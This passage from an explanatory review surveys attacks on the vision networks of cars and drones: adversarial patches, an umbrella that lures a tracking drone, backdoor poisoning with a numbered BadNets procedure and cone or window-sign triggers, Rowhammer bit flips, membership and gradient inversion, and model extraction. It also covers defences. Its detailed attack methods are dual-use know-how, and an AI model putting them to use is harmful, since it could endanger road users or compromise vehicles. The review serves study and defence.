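|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (CNN) | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| YOLOv8 (CNN) | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
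| DETR (CNN with a transformer) | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

All three detectors resisted the patches best at 90 metres, where the patches were 30 pixels wide instead of 50. When the team reduced the widths to 30, 20 and 10 pixels at the three heights, YOLOv8's average precision recovered to 0.94. Two kinds of patch designed without using a detector barely affected YOLOv8.

Printed patches have had mixed results. Du and colleagues (2022) placed them on and around real cars and reduced a detector's object scores by 25% to 85%, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). The position of the patch also matters. In a street filmed from about 40 metres up, roof patches left the detector with 20% to 34% of its original score, while strips around the car left it with 43% to 75%, according to a table that Woo and Lee credit to Du and colleagues in *Digital-to-Physical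 Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026).

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the strips were more effective than the roof patch, reducing scores by 86% compared with 73%. They suggest that the strips depend on exact placement, whereas a roof patch stays aligned with the car. Simply covering part of a roof also has an effect, since a random patch cut average precision from 56% to 20%. The optimised patch cut it to 6%.

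In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) separated these effects more carefully. They restricted each pattern to colours and details that a printer could reproduce and a drone's camera could capture, then compared it with an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulated views from about 20 to 60 metres up, the share of vehicles missed by four CNN detectors was at most 2.6 percentage points higher with their patterns than with the ordinary decal. Some networks that label each pixel were much more vulnerable.

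Shrestha and colleagues also put printed decals on model cars and recorded no successes. The test was small, so the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, and the result does not rule out the 12.1% they had predicted from simulation. Against a network that labels each pixel, their patterns tailored to single images succeeded on all 24 test images, while one printable pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of them. Tailored patterns are impractical on a real car because the owner can't reprint the roof whenever a drone changes height.

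### A crime or self-defence

Capturing a drone can be a crime or self-defence, depending on who is flying it and why. Xie and colleagues point out that someone fleeing the police could use the umbrella to capture the drone following them. Smugglers could do the same to a border patrol drone, and the attack could also endanger a rescue drone. But someone being stalked with a drone could capture it, identify the pilot and recover the drone's flight logs as evidence.

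The umbrella would be unreliable for self-defence. It brought the Mini 4 Pro within 6 metres in only three of ten flights, and a failed attempt could leave the stalker's camera closer than before. A crashing drone can also hurt the person holding the umbrella or someone nearby.

This double use complicates disclosure. UC Irvine (2026) says the team told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness, and Xie and colleagues say they did so before making any of the work public. They also released their code, data and optimised patterns, which help manufacturers test their products but are equally available to criminals and to people being stalked. A fix would protect both police drones and stalkers' drones, because the software can't detect why someone has opened an umbrella. DroneXL asked DJI for comment, but its February 2026 article reports no reply.

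Xie, the lead author, said in the university's statement that using such drones in public, or for security and policing, "should be reconsidered" if they are this easy to control. DroneXL argues that no single software patch is likely to remove the weakness, because the drone relies on the camera to judge distance. A manufacturer could require a second measurement before the drone moves closer. The drone could then stop if the shrinking box suggests that the person is walking away but a depth sensor shows the gap closing. Small, cheap drones often lack such a sensor, and an attacker with lights might also be able to deceive a stereo camera.

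Checking only whether the bounding box behaves like a person is less promising. PercepGuard, a defence that looks for implausible changes in the box's shape and movement, raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the original patterns, but in only 2.8% against patterns redesigned to keep the box person-shaped. VOGUES, which also checks body pose, raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases against redesigned patterns, but gave a false alarm in 66.3% of cases with ordinary umbrellas.

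## Tampering with training data, weights and hardware

The stickers, lights and umbrellas in the earlier sections fool networks that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who can access a network's training data or stored weights can create a weakness instead of searching for one.

Data poisoning is tampering with a network's training data. Crude poisoning makes the network worse in general, which developers are likely to notice. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on military object detection, points out that thorough testing would expose a detector that always fails on one class. A backdoor is harder to find because it has no effect until its trigger appears.

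### How training plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the basic method in *BadNets* (2017). Applied to road signs, it works like this:

1. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some training images of stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit".
2. The developer trains the network on the whole dataset in the usual way.
3. The developer tests the network on clean images, finds nothing wrong and installs it in cars.
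4. The attacker sticks the same square on a real stop sign, and the network reads it as a speed limit.

According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), poisoning a modest fraction of the images gave BadNets a very high success rate without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

Ordinary training is enough to plant the backdoor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images carry the square and the attacker's label. A network that ignores the square gets those labels wrong, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit them. The square always looks the same, so a few filters can detect it, and responding to it does not reduce accuracy on the other 9,900 images. Testing on images without the square does not reveal how the network responds to it, however many images are used.

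### Traffic cones that redirect a lane

Lane detectors output lines instead of classes, so the attacker redraws the lane markings in the training labels. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying beside it, at a set position near the lane boundary. They poisoned 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%).

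On clean images, the direction of travel implied by the lanes that the poisoned networks detected was off by an average of 0.5 to 2.8 degrees, about the same as for untampered networks. When the cones appeared, the average error rose to between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees across four types of lane detector. The cones barely affected untampered networks. Poisoning 20 images was almost as effective as poisoning 100.

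Han and colleagues also found a way to poison images whose labels look correct. Training software usually shrinks each image first, and common shrinking methods rely heavily on certain pixels. An attacker can change those pixels so that a picture of a right-hand bend becomes a left-hand bend with two cones when shrunk. The label "right" looks correct to someone inspecting the original picture, but the network is trained on the shrunken one. This version of the attack caused average errors of 21 to 35 degrees. In a demonstration, the poisoned network in a small unmanned vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit trees beside the road.

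Later backdoor triggers blend in better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used shapeless mud spots on the road or lens. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to add mud or a traffic cone where the network was most sensitive. They poisoned 10% of a large set of city and motorway images. One network's accuracy on clean images fell only from 75.0% to 74.2%, while the attack succeeded 76% of the time on average. Attacks that shift the lanes sideways succeeded 74% of the time with digital mud, but only 57% of the time in 100 photographs of real cones. The attacker also has to know which type of network the developer will train.

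### Triggers for LiDAR

A LiDAR trigger must reflect laser pulses in a distinctive way. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) coated a metal plate of about 20 by 30 centimetres with titanium dioxide paint and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. The materials cost less than $10. The researchers poisoned 15% of the training data and changed the labels so that the network would shrink the box around a car with the sign.

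In outdoor recordings made for the study, the attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against three LiDAR detectors, whose average precision on clean data stayed at about 90%. Many of the reported rates are multiples of 1/49, so the test probably used about 49 samples. With a sample that small, the true rate behind the 94% result (46 of 49) could be as low as 83%. For one detector, poisoning 5% of the training data instead of 15% reduced the success rate to 70%.

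Sensor fusion gave little protection. A network that combined camera and LiDAR data shrank the car's bounding box in 96% of cases and failed to detect the car at all in 58%, even though the camera images in the poisoned training examples were unaltered. White paper signs without the special coating still triggered the backdoor 46% of the time, so ordinary window signs might trigger it by accident, which would give developers a chance to discover it.

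In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) added a cluster of points to cars in 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%) and left every label correct. The detector, PointPillars, learned to associate the cluster with cars. When they added it to pedestrians and cyclists, the detector classified 73% of them as cars and missed most of the rest. With a random cluster of the same size, used in the same way, it classified 42% as cars and missed the others. Optimising the cluster's shape therefore gave the attacker more control, but extra points alone were enough to disrupt detection. Parsons and Li inserted all the points digitally and built no physical object. The detector's average precision on clean data fell by 6.1 points, which a careful developer might notice.

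### Signs, people and drones

A detector can output several boxes for one object, so a backdoor may add a box with the wrong label without removing the correct one. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, made detectors misidentify real give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, used photographs of real signs with physical triggers to check whether detectors still found the true sign. In one test of the older BadDet method, Faster R-CNN detected the attacker's chosen sign 94% of the time and the true sign 99% of the time, so the car's software would then have to choose between them.

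Hiding a sign was harder still. Attacks that altered only the training data hid real signs from two CNN detectors, FCOS and Faster R-CNN, in 0.5% to 15% of cases. Success rose to about 60% when Dunnett and colleagues also changed the loss function to penalise the network for detecting signs that carried the trigger. An attacker can make that change only by controlling the training. A transformer-based detector was more vulnerable, and one data-only attack hid signs from it about 70% of the time.

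The trigger's position matters too. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, which combines a CNN with a transformer, to respond to a pattern in the top-left corner of the image. When they tested the pattern at 144 positions, the backdoor worked only about 4% of the time. To make it work elsewhere, they trained with pictures of a mug at many positions, sizes and angles.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Clean performance, compared with untampered network | Effect of trigger |
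|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, lane detection (Han and colleagues) | 0.6–2.8% | Almost unchanged | 18.5–25.7° average error |
| Mud, lane detection (Liao and colleagues) | 10% | 74.2% against 75.0% | 76% success, digital |
| Window sign, LiDAR (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 15% | About 90%; no comparison | 90–94% success, real recordings |
| Point cluster, LiDAR (Parsons and Li) | 0.5% | 57.5 against 63.6 | 73% read as cars, digital |
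| Coloured square, signs on FCOS (Dunnett and colleagues) | 50%, plus control of training | 56.4 against 58.5 | 60% of real signs hidden |

*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) provides the closest evidence for drones that follow people. A printed trigger on a person made a backdoored tracker draw a much smaller box than it should. Like the patterned umbrella, such a trigger could bring a drone closer. The test used smartphone video, so it did not show how a drone would react to the error.

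### Where an attacker could get in

Public datasets are the easiest training data to tamper with, because an attacker can publish an altered copy and wait for developers to download it. Han and colleagues point to the outside companies that many developers pay to label images, which could introduce false labels. Parsons and Li consider false labels a less realistic threat, since developers review contractors' work and carmakers control their own labelling closely. They suggest that an attacker could instead put an unusual object on cars that data-collection vehicles are likely to film, so that the recordings would be genuine and correctly labelled.

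Such an attack could also target data from a carmaker's customer fleet, but the size of the dataset may protect it. Poisoning 0.5% of 10 million frames would take 50,000 frames. If each encounter supplied 50 frames, the object would have to appear in 1,000 encounters that the carmaker selected for training. Far fewer might be enough if the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned frames than on their share of the dataset. Han and colleagues' results with 20 and 100 images hint at this, but their whole dataset was small.

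Developers also download pretrained backbones or pay others to train their networks. Li and colleagues describe BadEncoder, an attack in which one compromised image encoder passes its backdoor to every model built on it. A carmaker could therefore end up with a backdoor even if its own data is clean. An attacker who controls the software update system could skip poisoning and replace the weights directly.

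### Finding and removing backdoors

The remedy specific to poisoned data is a provenance record, which lists who collected, labelled and changed each file and includes a cryptographic fingerprint that reveals later edits. Such a record can expose an altered copy of a public dataset, but not an object that was already in the scene when the camera recorded it. Looking for odd images is also unreliable. When Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to find anomalies in 100 poisoned images, it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Inspecting images after the software has shrunk them would help against Han and colleagues' hidden cones.

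Backdoor scanners examine the finished network. Some try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small pattern that pushes many images towards one class. Han and colleagues could not use Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner of this kind, because lane detectors do not sort images into classes. Other tools check images while the network is in use. Dunnett and colleagues describe one that changes the background around an object and checks whether the confidence score stays unusually steady.

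Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger by training the network further on clean data or deleting some of its neurons.

| Remedy | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| 50 more passes through clean data | 63.7% | Not stated |
| Deleting 50 of 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer | 73.7% | Not stated |
| Deleting 400 of 512 | 15.9% | 21.2% |

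These figures come from Liao and colleagues' tests on one lane detector. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and the hiding attack still worked more than 40% of the time in most cases. A developer with far more clean data might do better, but would first need to know that the data were clean.

### Flipping bits in stored weights

An attacker can also change a network after training by flipping bits in the memory that holds its weights. The damage depends on how the computer represents each number. In 32-bit floating point, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and 23 give the fraction:

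```
             sign  exponent  fraction
0.5           0    01111110  000...0    2^(126 − 127) = 0.5
after flip    0    11111110  000...0    2^(254 − 127) ≈ 1.7 × 10^38
```

Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into a number so large that it can swamp everything the network calculates from it. Small computers often use 8-bit integers instead, where the top bit counts as −128:

```
5            00000101
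after flip   10000101    −128 + 5 = −123
```

The network multiplies each integer by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, this flip changes a weight from 0.05 to −1.23, which is serious but limited.

*GPUHammer* (2025) cites earlier work in which flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight reduced accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of all weights were vulnerable. If half the weights each have one vulnerable bit out of 32, about one random flip in 64 would hit a vulnerable bit, and 100 random flips would have a 79% chance of hitting at least one.

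Networks with 8-bit weights withstand random bit flips much better. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan used the slope of the loss to choose which bits to flip in the CNN ResNet-18. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1%. They flipped the bits in software, without attacking a memory chip.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program flips bits in a memory chip by reading certain rows of cells so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. *GPUHammer* used this attack to damage a network's weights on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics card. The computer in a car or drone may have different memory, so the attack may not work there.

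Rowhammer can flip bits only in vulnerable memory cells. *ROBBIN* (2026) reports that just 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, in different places on each device. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has about 5 million dangerous exponent bits, so roughly 2,500 of them would be in vulnerable cells, although some of those cells may flip only in the harmless direction. Wrecking the network is therefore fairly easy once Rowhammer works. Planting a backdoor this way is much harder, because the attacker needs to flip particular bits, and a stray flip in a sign or exponent bit can ruin the network and expose the attack.

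The attacker also has to run a program on the same computer. Cloud servers routinely run strangers' programs, but a car's driving computer normally runs only software that the manufacturer has approved. Someone who gets around that restriction may be able to change the steering commands directly, so flipping bits would mainly help an attacker who wants to leave little evidence. The stored file is unchanged, and a restart reloads the correct weights.

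### Protecting the weights

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. A common design corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, which would stop the single-flip attack on a floating-point weight. Three flips in the same block can escape detection, and Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (2019) that Rowhammer could get past such protection on server memory. Software can also check for changes by recalculating fingerprints of the weights while the network runs. *ObfusBFA* (2025) cites several such methods, including HASHTAG and RADAR. A damaged network can still give wrong outputs until the next check.

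A manufacturer can protect a network's weights from replacement by signing a fingerprint of the file with a secret key. The vehicle refuses any file that doesn't match the signed fingerprint, which blocks forged updates unless the attacker has the key. But a check made only at start-up misses bits that flip later, and the vehicle will accept a poisoned network if the manufacturer signed it without knowing about the backdoor.

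## What a trained network and its updates reveal

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a network's weights, but it doesn't stop anyone from studying the network for traces of its training data. The updates and features that connected cars exchange also carry traces of recordings. An attacker can exploit these traces without obtaining the recordings. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) separates the risks to individuals, such as passengers and pedestrians, from the exposure of facts about whole cities and the theft of a manufacturer's models.

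### Membership inference

The simplest test of whether a record, such as one street photograph, was in a network's training data uses the loss L. The attacker gives the network a picture x with its correct label y and guesses that the picture was in the training data if

L(θ, x, y) < τ,

where θ stands for the weights and τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses.

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so they tend to pass the test. The test works better when the network overfits, meaning that it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't help with new ones. If the average loss is 0.05 on training pictures and 0.40 on new ones, a threshold between the two averages separates many of the pictures correctly, but it separates very few if the averages are 0.20 and 0.22.

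In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the loss test on a CNN trained on 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark. With an equal number of new photographs mixed in, the test was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because easy photographs have low losses whether or not the network trained on them.

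Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the threat to privacy. Suppose that 1,000 of a million pictures were in the training data, and compare two tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of training pictures flagged) | 50% | 5% |
| False-positive rate (share of other pictures flagged) | 1% | 0.001% |
| Accuracy on an equal mix | 74.5% | 52.5% |
| Training pictures flagged | 500 | 50 |
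| Other pictures flagged | 9,990 | 10 |
| Share of flagged pictures that were in the training data | 5% | 83% |

Test A has the higher accuracy, but almost all the pictures it flags are false alarms. Test B finds few training pictures, but an attacker can mostly trust its results. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss test identified none of their CNN's training photographs.

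Their own attack, LiRA, accounts for how difficult each picture is. The attacker trains many similar networks, called shadow models, some with the picture and some without it, and then calculates

Λ = p(loss | trained with the picture) / p(loss | trained without it).

Suppose the losses on a picture of an overturned lorry average 0.5 for networks trained with it and 1.5 for networks trained without it, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4. If the losses follow normal distributions and the target network's loss is 0.6, Λ is about 22, which is good evidence of membership. For a picture of an empty motorway, the averages might be 0.05 and 0.06, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. A loss of 0.05 then gives a Λ of only 1.06, even though the loss is much lower than for the lorry.

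At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many training examples as earlier attacks did. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls it the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models. An attacker targeting a carmaker would need driving data similar to the carmaker's and enough computing power to train many driving networks.

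### Membership tests on driving images

He, Rahimian and colleagues (2019), in *Segmentations-Leak*, tested membership inference on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In one set of tests, they trained the target CNNs on 2,975 images from the Cityscapes dataset. The attacker knew neither the design of these networks nor their training data, and trained a shadow model of a different design on BDD100K, another driving dataset.

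Two earlier attacks, adapted from image classifiers, reached an AUC of about 63% in these tests. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random training image a higher score than a random new one, so 50% is no better than chance. A method by He and colleagues got better results by keeping the loss at every position in the image and training a second network to recognise patterns that indicate membership. The method skips patches where the target network is very confident. Road surface fills much of a typical image but gives little evidence of membership, because the network labels it well in new images too. The edges between the road and other things give more evidence.

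These results show that networks trained on driving images can reveal whether an image was in their training set, but AUC is an average measure and doesn't show whether an attacker could confidently identify any single training image. The attacker also needs the correct label for every pixel. The training set had only 2,975 images. A large fleet can record far more, and a network trained on far more images would probably overfit less.

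Object detectors also leak whether an image was in their training set. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, drew a detector's predicted boxes on a blank canvas and trained another network to infer membership from the drawing. The attack worked on both one-stage and two-stage detectors without access to their weights.

In all these attacks, the attacker must already have the picture and learns only that a developer trained on it. That could matter if the training set itself is sensitive, for example if it contains only recordings of crashes. He and colleagues point out that the owner of a dataset could use the same test to detect unauthorised use.

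### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct a network's training data from the network itself. A common method starts with a blank or random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's confidence score for a chosen class. The calculation resembles the one for an adversarial example, but the attacker also favours images that look natural.

Xie and colleagues describe the aim of model inversion as recovering part of the training set, such as human faces. Carlini and colleagues more cautiously say that it recovers aggregate details of a class rather than individual training examples. How much this difference matters depends on what the classes are. If each class in a face-recognition network is one person, an image typical of the class may look like that person. In a driving detector, the class "pedestrian" covers every pedestrian in the training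 data, so an image typical of the class would be a generic figure and would not show who crossed a particular road, what they wore or where the car was.

Recovering an individual training picture is a different attack, called training data extraction, and it requires the network to have memorised that picture.

### How an update can give away its input

In federated learning, vehicles train a shared network on their own recordings and send changes in the network's weights, instead of images, to a server. It is one of the main techniques that *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (Islam and Zulkernine, 2025) reviews for protecting data from connected vehicles. In the simplest version, each vehicle takes one batch of images and calculates the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The server averages the gradients from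 many vehicles and uses the result to update the network.

A gradient can contain an exact copy of the data behind it. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has a separate weight for every input. For a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Let c be the slope of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the slopes with respect to w₁, w₂ and b are c·x₁, c·x₂ and c. Dividing the first two by the third removes c and leaves the inputs. Suppose that a vehicle's input is (2, 5) and c is 0.3:

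```
what the vehicle sends      what the server calculates

bias gradient      0.3
weight gradient 1  0.6      0.6 / 0.3 = 2
weight gradient 2  1.5      1.5 / 0.3 = 5
```

The server recovers the input exactly, without guessing or knowing the label. If this is the network's first layer, the input is the image itself. The only requirement is that c is not zero, so the neuron must be active for that image.

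### Why batches, convolution and averaging make recovery harder

A batch combines several images into one gradient. If the same neuron also responds to a second input, (4, 1), with a c of 0.1, the bias gradient is 0.4 and the weight gradients are 1.0 and 1.6. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (2.5, 4), a blend that matches neither input. If c is −0.1 for the second input, the result is (1, 7), which doesn't lie between the two inputs.

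The server can sometimes separate the inputs again. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts with neurons that respond to only one image in the batch. If another neuron responds only to (4, 1), the server can recover that input by division. It then uses its own copy of the network to calculate that input's contribution to every gradient and subtracts it. The first neuron's gradients become 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 again, which reveal (2, 5). Each recovered image can expose others, and the server tends to recover unusual images first because they activate neurons that rarely respond.

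Convolution causes a different problem, because each filter uses the same weights at every position. Let δ(i, j) be the slope of the loss with respect to the filter's output at row i and column j. In the notation of the first section, the gradients are

∂L/∂W(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ δ(i, j) · X(i + u, j + v) and ∂L/∂b = Σᵢ Σⱼ δ(i, j).

Dividing a first-layer filter's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives a weighted average of all the 3×3 windows in the image. An image 224 pixels wide and high has 49,284 of these windows. A first layer of 64 filters gives only 1,792 gradient values, and so 1,792 equations, for the image's 150,528 pixel values. Later layers give more equations, but these are harder to solve.

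Many CNN classifiers have a fully connected layer near the end, and dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient there returns the layer's input. But that input consists of features that earlier layers have transformed, often by replacing negative values with zero. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this zeroing can remove almost half of the signal.

When division fails, an attacker can search for an image that would produce the same gradient. If g is the gradient that the vehicle sent, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

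D(∇L(x), g) + λ · R(x),

where D measures the difference between two gradients, R penalises unnatural images and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derive an upper limit on the error, part of which grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixels. Going from one image to 64 multiplies that part by 8, and going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 multiplies it by 7. The proof assumes that the search has a single smooth minimum, which is rarely true of deep networks, but their experiments showed the same trend.

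Vehicles can also train for several steps before sending anything. Suppose a car goes through 500 images five times in batches of 50. It takes 50 steps, each with slightly different weights, and sends only the total change. Guo and colleagues found that this practice resists attacks that search for a matching gradient.

Averaging across vehicles helps only if the server can't read each vehicle's update first. Encryption can enforce this by revealing only the sum.

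### The best gradient attacks of 2025 and 2026

The results depend more on the network and on what the server is allowed to do than on the batch size. Several studies measure image quality by PSNR, which is 20 · log₁₀(255 / e). Here e is the typical error in brightness levels. A PSNR of 20 means an error of about 25 levels out of 255, and a PSNR of 40 means about 2.5.

| Study | What the server does | Network | Images in batch | Result |
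|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Only observes | Two fully connected layers | 64 | 99.7% recovered |
| | | | 128 | 94.7% recovered |
| | | | 256 | 17.5% recovered |
| Gong and colleagues | Alters the weights | Four-layer CNN | 64 | Average PSNR 90.7 |
| | | | 256 | Average PSNR 41.6 |
| Valadi and colleagues | Only observes | YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR | 1 | Noise or faint overall colour |

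In the table, the first two studies' results are for ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered images exactly, together with their labels, but only from networks that begin with a fully connected layer. They leave convolutional first layers and training over several local steps to future work. With 128 images, they recovered every CIFAR-100 image but only 1.7% of those from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the server could alter the network's settings and had a batch of similar images, recovery stayed above 90% for several hundred images on many datasets.

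Gong and colleagues attacked CNNs by changing the weights before sending the network out. They gave the first convolutional layer random weights, made the other convolutional layers pass their input through almost unchanged, and set the fully connected layer so that different images would tend to activate different neurons. Division at that layer then returned a randomly mixed version of an image, with the negative values removed. To recover the image, they searched for the most compressible one that fitted these values, which works because a few numbers can describe most of a photograph. They compared seven earlier attacks on ImageNet at a batch size of 256. Four produced nothing recognisable, and the others had a PSNR below 15. Their own attack averaged 41.6, but that average may combine near-perfect copies with failures, because the PSNR of a single recovered image can exceed 100.

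The same approach can get around encryption that reveals only the sum of the vehicles' contributions. The server sends each vehicle differently altered weights, so that each vehicle's contribution ends up in a different part of the sum. With ten participants and 640 images in all, Gong and colleagues reached an average PSNR of 51.9. But a network altered this way can't detect much, so a car would probably notice if it tested the network on a few recordings before training. Guo and colleagues recommend that participants check the networks they receive.

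*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the networks used in cars and drones. It reports attacks on the CNN detectors YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet and the hybrid detector DETR. The attacking server had the gradient from a single everyday photograph and the correct labels, but it recovered no recognisable object from any of the three detectors when they were in normal training mode.

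To check whether their search was too weak, they moved step by step from random noise towards the true photograph and compared each step with ten random moves of the same size. The random move matched the gradient better in 88% to 97% of comparisons on average, so the gradient gave the search almost no guidance towards the photograph.

Valadi and colleagues attribute much of YOLOv8-nano's resistance to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch. When they used fixed values instead, the attack recovered faint but visible shapes. They did not test servers that alter the network or attackers with a learned model of what the images usually look like, and either might recover more detail.

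Two smaller findings affect how well these results apply to driving. According to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), the server can often work out the batch size from the gradient, so keeping the batch size secret adds little protection unless the gradient is noisy. The attack in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) separates the images in a batch, but it relies on having many more classes than images, so that a single image dominates most classes. A driving detector may have only ten or so classes, and cars appear in most of its images, so this attack should work less well.

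All these experiments used benchmark photographs, medical images or other non-driving data. They show that sending gradients instead of images does not guarantee privacy. However, the detector results suggest that a server that only observes would struggle to rebuild street scenes from a modern detector's updates.

### Images rebuilt from shared features

Cars can also exchange data while driving, so that one car can warn another about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) describes three options. Cars can send raw sensor data, which requires a lot of bandwidth, or only their final detections, which requires little. The middle option is to send the features that a network computes before it produces its detections. These features help the receiving car more than the final detections do, but they also contain more information about the scene.

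Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, tested whether a receiving car could rebuild the sender's camera images. They used CoBEVT, a transformer-based system in which cars share features arranged as a map seen from above. They trained a second network on pairs of features and images, then gave it features from new scenes. An attacker could make such pairs just by running their own recordings through the model, because most systems of this kind assume that every car runs the same one.

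The rebuilt images showed the type and colour of nearby vehicles. Wang and colleagues warn that criminals could use this to track particular cars, including police cars, without being there. The images were far from exact copies, with an average PSNR of 13.4 (an error of about 54 brightness levels out of 255) and a structural similarity to the originals of 0.35, where 1 means identical. The test used simulated driving scenes and did not measure whether faces or number plates were readable.

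Wang and colleagues trained a small network to hide visual details. It lowered the PSNR of the rebuilt images only to 12.9 and their structural similarity to 0.347, and it barely affected the system's ability to label the road map. The rebuilt images were less realistic by another measure, but the attacker's network made large errors even without this protection.

*General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) also describes shared features as vulnerable to reconstruction. How many people this could affect depends on whether manufacturers adopt feature sharing. *Multi-agent Collaborative Perception for Robotic Fleet* (Singh, Raut and Choudhary, 2024) reports that sharing final detections is more common in industry, and sharing features in academic research. Images can't be reconstructed from final detections, but the detections still show where people and vehicles are.

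### Stealing the network through queries

Model extraction means copying a network by studying how it responds. For a simple linear model, a few queries are enough. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The input (0, 0) gives 0.1, so b is 0.1. The input (1, 0) gives 0.5, so w₁ is 0.4, and the input (0, 1) gives −0.2, so w₂ is −0.3.

A deep network has far too many weights for an attacker to work them out from its answers, so the attacker usually trains a substitute instead. The attacker sends the target many images and uses its answers as training labels. Confidence scores make this more efficient than class names alone because they also show how close the target came to giving another answer. The substitute can behave much like the target even if its weights are completely different.

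An attacker can collect few answers from a network in a moving car. Collecting 100,000 would take 69 days of nonstop driving if each required a one-minute drive past a sign. If the attacker instead put the car's computer on a workbench and showed its camera ten images a second on a screen, it would take less than three hours. Even then, the attacker might see only a dashboard symbol or a steering command, unless the device also exposes the network's bounding boxes and confidence scores.

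### Timing, power and electromagnetic signals

A side channel is a physical effect of a computation that reveals information about that computation. Gupta and Passerone list side channels and model extraction among eight ways to attack a connected car's vision system. Xie and colleagues count the theft of a network's architecture or weights as a loss of the manufacturer's "proprietary privacy".

Timing mainly reveals the architecture. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters of size 3×3, applied at 10,000 positions, performs about 369 million multiplications. On a chip that performs 100 billion a second, this takes 3.7 milliseconds. With 128 filters, it takes 7.4 milliseconds. An attacker who can time each layer can therefore rule out many designs, though different combinations of filter size and filter count can take the same time.

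Power use can reveal a network's weights, because a chip's consumption depends slightly on the bits it processes. For example, a chip might multiply a known input of 3 by a secret weight. A weight of 5 gives 15, or 00001111 in binary, which has four ones, while a weight of 4 gives 12, or 00001100, which has two. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can predict the power use for each one over many known inputs and keep the weight whose predictions best match the measurements. Electromagnetic measurements work much the same way, with a probe held close to the chip instead of a connection to its power supply.

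These methods are easiest on simple chips that perform one multiplication at a time. A car's computer performs many at once, so their signals overlap, and its network may have millions of weights. The attacker also needs long, close access to the device, but anyone can get that by buying a drone or a used driving computer. If every unit of that product carries the same network, an attacker who extracts it from one unit has the network used in all of them.

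### What an attacker can do with a copy

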